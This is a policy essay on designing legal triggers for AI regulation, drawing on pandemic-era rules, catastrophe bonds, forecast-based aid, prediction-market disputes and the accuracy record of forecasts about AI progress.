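Germany's "emergency brake" of April 2021 imposed restrictions automatically, without a committee's decision. The federal and state governments had agreed on a similar brake in March, but several states did not apply it consistently. Parliament then wrote the trigger into federal law. The *Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases in Humans* (2021) used the number of new COVID-19 infections per 100,000 residents over seven days, which the national public health institute published for every district. If a district's number exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions began there two days after the third day.

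A household could then meet only one other person, not counting that person's young children. People had to stay home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. unless they had an accepted reason. Restaurants could sell only takeout. Theaters, gyms and most shops closed, although many shops could take customers by appointment until the number passed 150. Schools alternated between classroom and home teaching above 100 and mostly closed above 165. Restrictions ended two days after a district had spent five consecutive working days below the limit. Because the test for lifting restrictions was longer than the test for imposing them, a district hovering around 100 didn't keep opening and closing. The scheme expired on June 30.

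The trigger worked as written, and Germany's constitutional court later upheld the curfews and contact limits. But it gave little warning, because legislators had passed the law in the middle of a wave. IamExpat's *New "emergency brake" corona restrictions apply from Saturday in Germany* reports that about 351 of Germany's roughly 400 districts and cities were already above 100 when the brake took effect, so most places faced restrictions immediately. An AI trigger that legislators pass only after a frightening incident could easily apply immediately too.

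How much the restrictions helped is less clear. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) compared infection growth before and after the brake in all 16 states. Infections fell steeply and fairly evenly afterwards. But growth had begun to slow about three weeks before the brake, around the Easter holidays, and had slowed more in states that already had strict contact limits. Hamburg, which had already imposed its own curfew, showed no significant further change. These patterns suggest that contact limits worked, but vaccination was also advancing, and the federal law applied to every state, so there was no comparison group.

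The evidence on night curfews comes from a cleaner test and is less encouraging. de Haas, Götz and Heim (2022), in *Measuring the effect of COVID-19-related night curfews in a bundled intervention*, studied the earlier winter wave in Hesse, where some counties had to add a curfew to the rules that all counties shared. The curfews had no statistically significant effect. A trigger can therefore activate at the right time but impose a requirement that does little good.

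### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank used observed counts to release money. After the slow international response to Ebola in 2014, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which insured the world's poorest countries by selling bonds and similar contracts. Investors earned interest and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions. The bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told an audience in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020), but the bonds' terms did not promise this.

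For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in the developing countries that the bank serves
- confirmed cases making up more than 20% of all reported cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an outside firm

The period set by the bonds began on December 31, 2019, when China reported the outbreak to the WHO. The outbreak first met the growth condition on March 31, but the calculation also needed data from the following week, and the firm announced the result only in mid-April. On April 27 the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, and it had transferred all of the money by the end of September. The poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition. By April 24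 they had 35,195, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020).

Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, blames much of the delay and complexity on the growth condition. Early case counts fluctuate, so waiting 12 weeks gives a steadier estimate, but those are the weeks when money can do most to contain an outbreak. The condition also made a payout less likely, which probably lowered the price of the insurance. If the pattern of reported cases had been slightly different, the bonds might not have paid out.

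The insurance from the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility did not pay out for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *The devil's in the detail* reports that about 1,700 people had died by July 2019, far more than the required 250, but the insurance also required 20 deaths in a second country, and no other country had recorded that many. The facility also had a smaller cash fund that a committee could spend at its discretion. That fund paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the country, so in this case judgment was faster than the formula. The bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, even though the COVID-19 payout was larger than the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums.

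Each added condition reduces the risk of a false alarm but raises the risk of missing a real emergency. If a real emergency has a 90% chance of satisfying each of six independent conditions in time, it has only a 53% chance of satisfying all six. Real conditions tend to be correlated, so the drop would usually be smaller. Companies facing a costly AI requirement would have the same reason as the bondholders to ask for more conditions.

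### Austin's staged alerts

Austin, Texas, also used an observed trigger, but it chose the thresholds with a model. In spring 2020 the city wanted to keep its hospitals from running out of intensive care beds while closing as little as possible. Yang, Sürer and colleagues built it a system that moved the city between four stages based on the seven-day average of daily new COVID-19 hospital admissions (*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, 2021).

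They preferred admissions to case counts, which rose and fell with the amount of testing, and to deaths, which came weeks after infection. To choose the thresholds, they fitted a model of the epidemic to local hospital data and estimated how far each stage reduced transmission. They then gave each day a penalty, which was 1 in the loosest stage and ten times higher in each stricter one, so a day in the strictest (red) stage counted as much as a thousand in the loosest. They ran 300 random simulations of the coming year and searched for the thresholds with the lowest total penalty that kept intensive care within its 331 beds in at least 95% of runs. The resulting policy, in October 2020, was to tighten restrictions at 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day and to stay in any stage for at least two weeks.

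They tested these thresholds and four alternatives on 300 new simulations:

| Rule | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity | Median days in the red stage |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized, four stages | 2.7% | 14 |
| Optimized, only two stages | 1.7% | 65 |
| Optimized for all hospital beds | 20% | 0 |
| France's thresholds, based on occupied intensive care beds | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard thresholds, based on new cases | 0% | 42 |

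The French rule did badly on both measures because it reacted to occupied beds, and by the time those filled, many future patients had already caught the virus. The comparison favors the Austin rule, since Yang and colleagues tested every rule in the model they had used to design their own. They also chose how much weight to give closures, and a lower weight would have produced different thresholds.

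That same month the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, and the modelers concluded that the two strictest stages should start earlier. To protect public trust, the city waited to announce the change until admissions were rising again. It entered the red stage on December 23, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on January 12. The red stage lasted 48 days, longer than the 0 to 16 days that the October simulations had projected as likely, partly because the city had since lowered the thresholds.

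Austin's experience is a good argument for choosing AI thresholds by simulation, because designers then have to state what they want to prevent and what they will give up to prevent it. It also supports letting someone revise the thresholds, under rules about when they must tell the public. Austin's modelers could estimate from months of data how much each stage slowed the virus, but nobody has comparable data on how much an audit or a pause would reduce the risk from AI.

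### Aid that a forecast releases

Humanitarian agencies have gone further and used forecasts to release money directly. The agency and its funder agree beforehand on a forecast, a threshold, a budget and a list of actions. When the forecast passes the threshold, the money goes out without a new appeal.

In July 2020 the UN's emergency fund used river forecasts to time its aid for floods in Bangladesh. It started preparations after a longer-range forecast, then released about $5.2 million after a shorter-range one a week later, before the flood peaked. The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that households that received early cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

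In 2018 scientists combined British rainfall forecasts with a model of cholera risk to predict which districts of Yemen were most likely to have outbreaks in the next few weeks. UNICEF and its partners used the predictions to decide where to send hygiene supplies and chlorine, but the predictions did not automatically release funds. Yemen had about 2,500 new suspected cases in one week that summer, compared with more than 50,000 in the same week of 2017. The drop is weak evidence that the forecasts helped, because many people had gained immunity in the 2017 epidemic and other aid had also increased. Suspected cases rose to more than 800,000 in 2019.

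Agencies can justify acting on imperfect forecasts because poor families still receive cash or clean water when the alarm is false, whereas a company that has to halt its work over a false alarm gets no comparable benefit.

### How accurate COVID-19 forecasts were

None of these cases shows how well a forecast trigger would have worked during COVID-19, but researchers kept a detailed record of forecasts from the pandemic. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from research teams. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The Hub also combined each week's forecasts into one, called the ensemble.

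*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* compares 28 models over 79 weeks, using a baseline that assumed next week's deaths would equal last week's. The score rewarded narrow ranges and penalized those that missed the outcome. On average, the ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, had 39% less error than the baseline. It beat every individual model, though the best came close, with 37% less error than the baseline. Nine other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble rarely gave the best forecast for a particular state and week, but it was also rarely among the worst. That consistency should matter to a regulator who has to choose a source before knowing which will do well.

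Accuracy fell as teams forecast further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, the error was roughly three to four times as large as at one week. The baseline's accuracy fell even faster, so more models beat it at four weeks than at one.

The forecasts were weakest when the epidemic changed direction. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the outcome fell inside the ensemble's 95% range less than 80% of the time.

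Cases were harder to predict than deaths, which follow infection by weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline for states. When cases grew quickly in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. Models predicted an increase most often just as cases were peaking. After repeated failures, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. Any law that depended on those forecasts would have been left without them in the middle of a wave, so a forecast trigger needs a backup source.

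Forecasting tools have since improved. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes an AI system that writes and tests forecasting programs. Fourteen of these programs beat the Hub's ensemble on past COVID-19 hospital data, but that doesn't show that they would predict a new wave.

### What carries over to AI

The case for combining forecasts carries over best from epidemics to AI, because it depends only on forecasters making different mistakes. Comparing every forecaster with a simple baseline is just as useful, since a panel on AI risk shouldn't decide anyone's legal duties if its forecasts are no more accurate than assuming this year will be the same as last year.

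The scoring is much harder to copy for AI. The Hub had new outcomes every week from 55 places, so the CDC could discover within months that the case forecasts were unreliable. There are no such data for an AI disaster without precedent. AI-enabled cyberattacks might provide them if victims had to report attacks in a standard way, although counts would then rise with better reporting, as COVID-19 case counts did with more testing.

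Epidemics also follow a mechanism that scientists understand. Infected people infect others, and some of them reach the hospital after a fairly predictable delay, so many of the people who will need beds next week are already infected. Even so, *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* notes a general view that forecast accuracy falls rapidly beyond a month. Abaluck proposes using forecasts of up to a year ahead for AI, and there is no agreed model of AI's dangers.

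During COVID-19, forecasters did poorly at turning points, tending to underestimate a wave until it was well under way. This is the most worrying result for a rule triggered by forecasts. An AI rule should therefore also have a trigger based on observed events, so that a serious incident or a dangerous test result can start the duty even while forecasters still forecast a low risk.

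## Writing the question that the trigger depends on

A forecasting question has to describe a danger so exactly that people who disagree about AI will later agree on whether it happened. "AI causes a catastrophe" is too vague. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, counts as catastrophic both more than a million deaths and intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. Although officials can count deaths, they would have no way to name the day on which democratic norms collapsed.

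A definition can be exact and still be useless as a trigger. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, has used a definition of existential catastrophe that includes world GDP staying below $1 trillion for a million years, which no one could confirm in time to act. At a 2023 workshop, the forecasting platform Metaculus defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Anyone could check that within a day, but officials also express concern about floods and train crashes, so the definition would include ordinary disasters.

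### Abaluck's five components

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as specific as a prediction market contract, and lists five components that each one must specify. The example uses a hypothetical OpenAI model called GPT-7. The conditioning event, which forecasters must assume, is that OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people. The horizon is June 1, 2029, and the geographic scope is the whole world. The fifth component is the model's causal role, which requires access to GPT-7 to be either a "but-for" cause, meaning that the incident would not have happened without it, or a substantial contributing factor.

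This is far better than "AI causes a catastrophe", but it still has gaps. The horizon is a fixed date, so a release in January 2028 would leave about 17 months for a disaster to occur, while a release at the end of May would leave only 12. The list also omits who decides whether the model's contribution was substantial.

### Building the example rule's event

An invented law, the example rule, would put a duty on frontier developers when forecasters see a high enough risk of an AI-enabled attack on essential services. A first draft might just say "a major AI cyberattack". Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had similar wording and covered attacks that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, "in some important way". The question resolved No, but if a costly duty had depended on it, lawyers would have fought over "major" and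 "important".

The drafters might then try "an attack that significantly disrupts essential services". RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) shows how broad such wording can be. Its examples of disruption included a two-hour outage and losses above $1 million, and the list was open-ended. An attack that took down a clinic's booking system for an afternoon might count, and developers would object that the law was not meant for such cases. The drafters can fix this by adding a numerical threshold, so that the attack must cut off power, water or hospital service to at least one million people for a day.

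The number needs a unit, because electricity companies count customers, and a family of four is usually one customer. The example rule counts residents, which for hospitals means the people living in areas where emergency departments have stopped taking patients. The threshold is so high that even the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours, would not have met it. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) describes that attack as the first documented attack on critical infrastructure controls to cause a large blackout.

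"AI-enabled" is harder to fix. The RAND question counted any attack that credible reports called "AI-powered" or something similar, and AI-written phishing emails could be enough. Its background notes cite a 2025 survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organizations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, the label will fit almost every attack. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* used a narrower standard. One user wondered whether the CrowdStrike software failure might already count if ChatGPT had written the faulty code, and the question's creator later ruled out cases in which AI was merely a "research assistant". That would exclude a criminal who plans an attack with an AI system's help, which is a large part of what the example rule is meant to cover.

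The example rule therefore requires that an AI system found the weakness, wrote the attack code or directed the intrusion, and that the attack would probably not have reached this scale without it. Investigators will sometimes lack the evidence to tell whether an attack meets these conditions. The second condition also depends on who the attackers were, since an experienced military unit might have reached the same scale without AI. But unlike the RAND question, the rule doesn't require a state attacker, because amateurs with a capable model are at least as worrying.

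Suppose the draft now sets a deadline of "before July 1". RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2026) reports that the crowd's forecast on the RAND question fell from 15% about five months before its deadline to 4% when it closed. Some of that fall would have happened even if the danger had stayed the same, because less time remained for an attack. A trigger with a fixed deadline would therefore grow less sensitive as the date approached. A window that always covers the 12 months after the forecast would fix this.

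Which countries the question covers is partly a political choice. The RAND question counted attacks in 19 countries. Poland was not one of them, so a blackout there would not have counted. A national law is easier to defend if it counts only harm at home, but the first attack of this kind may well happen abroad. The example rule counts only domestic harm, and its drafters could treat a foreign attack as a separate warning sign.

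The invented event now reads:

> Within 12 months of the forecast, a cyberattack cuts off electricity, running water or emergency hospital care for at least one million residents of the country for at least 24 hours in a row. Residents affected by the same attack in different places are counted together. An AI system found the weakness, wrote the attack code or directed the intrusion, and the attack would probably not have reached this scale without it. An independent board decides whether these conditions were met within six months of the attack. Forecasters assume that no new duty starts under the rule.

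### Who decides whether it happened

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, has had expensive disputes over much simpler events. In 2025 it ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume at more than $200 million. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. The market first resolved to Yes and then, after UMA intervened, to No, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Traders alleged manipulation both times.

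A clearly worded question can still be resolved wrongly if the people who decide have a stake in the answer. Another Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the market paid out as Yes even though no qualifying agreement existed. *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, attributes this to one large token holder who cast a substantial number of votes. Liu and colleagues propose keeping a vote for routine disputes but letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who can penalize voters for a wrong answer.

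Only 558 of the roughly 140,000 Polymarket events in Wen and colleagues' data were disputed, but drafters can't easily predict which ones will be. When Wen and colleagues gave AI models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed events, the best model told them apart only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. They concluded that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports. Models were much better at settling disputes. The best matched UMA's final answer in about 90% of cases, though UMA's answer can itself be wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests that AI could handle a first round and leave ambiguous cases to people. The example rule's event should be rare enough for people to decide every case.

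The board should have no members who work for a developer, work for the regulator or bet on the outcome. It also needs a rule that any clarification of the question applies only to later forecasts, and that the board must publish it before those forecasts begin. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,549 official clarifications to Polymarket questions, most of them issued before anyone had proposed an outcome. A clarification can move money between traders in a market, but in a law it could start or end a duty.

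A ruling can follow a question's wording correctly and still not serve the question's purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

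Forecasters will take this into account, because they are predicting the board's ruling. If the true risk of a qualifying attack is 6% but they expect the board to find proof of AI's role in only two cases out of three, they should answer 4%. A second forecast, for an equally large cyberattack of any kind, would help because nobody would need to prove AI's role to score it.

### The catastrophe or an earlier indicator

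The event in the example rule is too rare for anyone to build a useful record of forecasts. Questions about an indicator, such as a benchmark score or a smaller attack, resolve much sooner, but the indicator may be a poor guide to the harm.

Biosecurity forecasts illustrate both problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A trigger based on the test result would have taken effect at once, while one based on forecasts of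 the result might have been too late to give any warning.

Later evidence suggested that the test might not mean much in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that benchmarks leave out hands-on skill and describes a randomized trial that measured it. Novices had eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to LLMs, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested only mid-2025 models, so it can't show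 that later ones are safe.

The two indicators moved the forecast of harm in opposite directions, so a drafter needs a way to choose between candidates. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method that ranks indicators by how much their outcome would change people's forecasts of an AI catastrophe. An indicator scores well if its possible outcomes would lead to very different forecasts and none of them is almost certain in advance. The questions this method produced were about nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. However, the ranking relies on the forecasters' beliefs about what leads to catastrophe, which may be wrong.

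The example rule could use Abaluck's idea of testing forecasters on more frequent events. The large attack would remain the trigger, but the regulator would also ask the same forecasters about smaller attacks that cause outages for 10,000 people for two hours. If they did badly on the smaller attacks, the regulator would have a reason to stop relying on them. Doing well would be weaker evidence that they can forecast large attacks, which may need different skills and luck.

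### The plain, conditional and causal forecasts

In the example rule, the last line of the event requires forecasters to assume that no new duty starts. Without that line, they would give the overall probability, which accounts for what regulators might do. Suppose the risk of an attack is 8% without the duty and 2% with it, and the duty has a 50% chance of starting. The overall probability is then 5%, but a regulator who found 5% tolerable and did nothing would face a risk of 8%.

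The causal effect of the duty is the change in risk that the duty itself brings about, here six percentage points. This effect can differ greatly from the gap between two conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for instance, put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted certain safeguards. The safeguards may not account for the whole difference, because a world that adopts them may be more careful in other ways too.

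A common cause can even reverse the apparent effect. Suppose that one year in five brings an international crisis, which makes both attacks and new duties more likely. In crisis years the duty starts 90% of the time, and in calm years 10%. Suppose also that the duty always halves the risk. Over 10,000 such years, the results would be:

| Kind of year | Years | Attacks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, with duty | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
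| Crisis, no duty | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Calm, with duty | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Calm, no duty | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| All years with duty | 2,600 | 188 | 7.2% |
| All years with no duty | 7,400 | 184 | 2.5% |

The duty halves the risk, from 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% if regulators never imposed it to 2.8% if they always did. But perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would be 7.2% with the duty and 2.5% without it, so the duty would seem to almost triple the risk. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a similar example in which North Korea's leadership affects both a US election and the risk of nuclear attack.

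The literal answer to "how likely is an attack if no duty starts?" is 2.5%, but the regulator needs to know the 5.6%. With a threshold anywhere between the two, the trigger would fail to act. The 2.5% is low because years without a duty are mostly calm. A forecast trigger makes this worse, since it is meant to start the duty when danger is high.

Better wording helps. The example rule could ask forecasters to suppose that a coin toss had blocked the duty, so that its absence tells them nothing about the danger. Panels and AI forecasters can answer that, but a market can't pay out on an imaginary coin toss. As dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, explains, conditional markets refund the bets if the condition isn't met, and their prices show only what tends to go together. (Refunds also affect traders' incentives.)

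Forecasters could also give separate answers for crisis and calm years, and the regulator would weight each answer by how likely that kind of year is, as in the 5.6% calculation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that ten yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for AI. Nobody has studied how well this method works, and it can only correct for causes that someone has thought of. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

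*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for the condition that occurs, which people can compare with the outcome, from forecasts for conditions that never occur. Whenever the example rule's trigger acts, nobody can score the forecast behind it, because the forecast assumed that the duty would not start and regulators can't rerun the year without the duty.

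## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Nobody can score forecasts of an AI disaster that hasn't happened, so the case for relying on forecasters depends on their record on AI questions that already have answers. Most of these questions concern test scores, mathematics or company revenue, and forecasters have usually expected too little progress on them, sometimes by many years. They have been more accurate about the wider economy. Of the few scored forecasts about harm, some were too high and others too low.

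### The 2022 tournament

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the event ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that then occurred:

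| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast would have set off a trigger with a 5% threshold, but the superforecasters' forecast would not. Neither forecast would have set off a trigger with a 10% threshold.

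If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them, so they may amount to one big surprise for the superforecasters rather than four. Even if the four outcomes always happened together, the implied chance would be at most 2.3%, the lowest number in the column.

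The participants overestimated progress in some other new technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off than the superforecasters in both cases because they again expected more progress.

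Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, but the median did not beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. That is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and simple formulas do well on both.

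The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their views on long-term risk, hoping to learn whose views deserve the most trust. It found almost no correlation. The most accurate forecasters were on both sides of the argument over AI's dangers, so a legislator could not settle it by asking them.

Forecasters had made similar errors before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated progress then and again in a follow-up contest for 2023. Experts underestimated it even more. But experts came closer than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, so a regulator can't assume that either group will be better on AI.

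### The expert panel that began in 2025

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month and will run through 2028. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A law that relied on a panel would need a rule about such members, since the law might bind their employers.

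Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 had already proved too low by that autumn. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including the panel's and those Todd made as a member. The coding and task-length figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

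| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
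| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The most serious forecasting error is on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. Todd had not expected AI to reach 97% until 2030.

The LiveCodeBench Pro miss looks larger than it was. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

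The third row uses METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed on May 11, METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached about twice that. The horizon jumps when companies release models, so a forecast can be out of date a week after it is made. An AI rule tied to a quarterly panel would regularly rely on forecasts that the panel's members no longer believed.

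Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will forecast 10%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

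Another reason to discount such early tallies is that they overstate how often forecasts were too low. A forecast that AI will score 32% by the end of the year is proved too low as soon as a model scores 40%, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the year is over. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus, using more than 435,000 forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had resolved before their scheduled date, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters appeared to be.

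Scoring only the questions that have resolved can make accurate forecasts look too low. If forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2030, perhaps eight will have happened by 2026, while none of the others can yet count as a failure. A researcher who scored only the resolved questions would find that events with a 20% forecast had happened every time. The olympiad question has this problem too, because it asked when AI would win gold and could resolve early only if AI won early. But the bias can't explain FrontierMath, where the score was nearly three times Todd's forecast with months still to go.

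The panel has since raised its estimates of AI's impact by 2040. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart, both groups' estimates rose, the superforecasters' by about twice as much. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. A regulatory trigger based on this panel's forecasts would have moved in the right direction, but slowly.

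A drafter also needs to check that a panel's number is a probability. In one LEAP question, members predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. A member who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario and one who thought that share barely more likely than not would both answer 23%, so the figure could not have served as a threshold.

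### A better record over one year

Forecasts made for the end of 2025 by a more self-selected group came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates a survey by the AI Digest, whose 421 respondents came mostly through X and a newsletter. Many were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the best score of 40.7%, and they were almost exactly right on a test of open-ended machine learning research. They overestimated AI's score on a set of real software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual).

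The short horizon and the recent data probably made the survey's forecasts more accurate. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% at about the time the survey opened. Optimism about AI seems to have mattered less, because respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner.

The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, the benchmark closest to the example rule. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions to test whether an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs. Respondents expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82%. Some had thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

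Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. These ratings resemble a real trigger more than any benchmark does, since a company's safeguards can depend on them. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would rise from low to medium, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

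A fourth question, about persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April. A company could disable a legal trigger tied to its own rating by removing the category.

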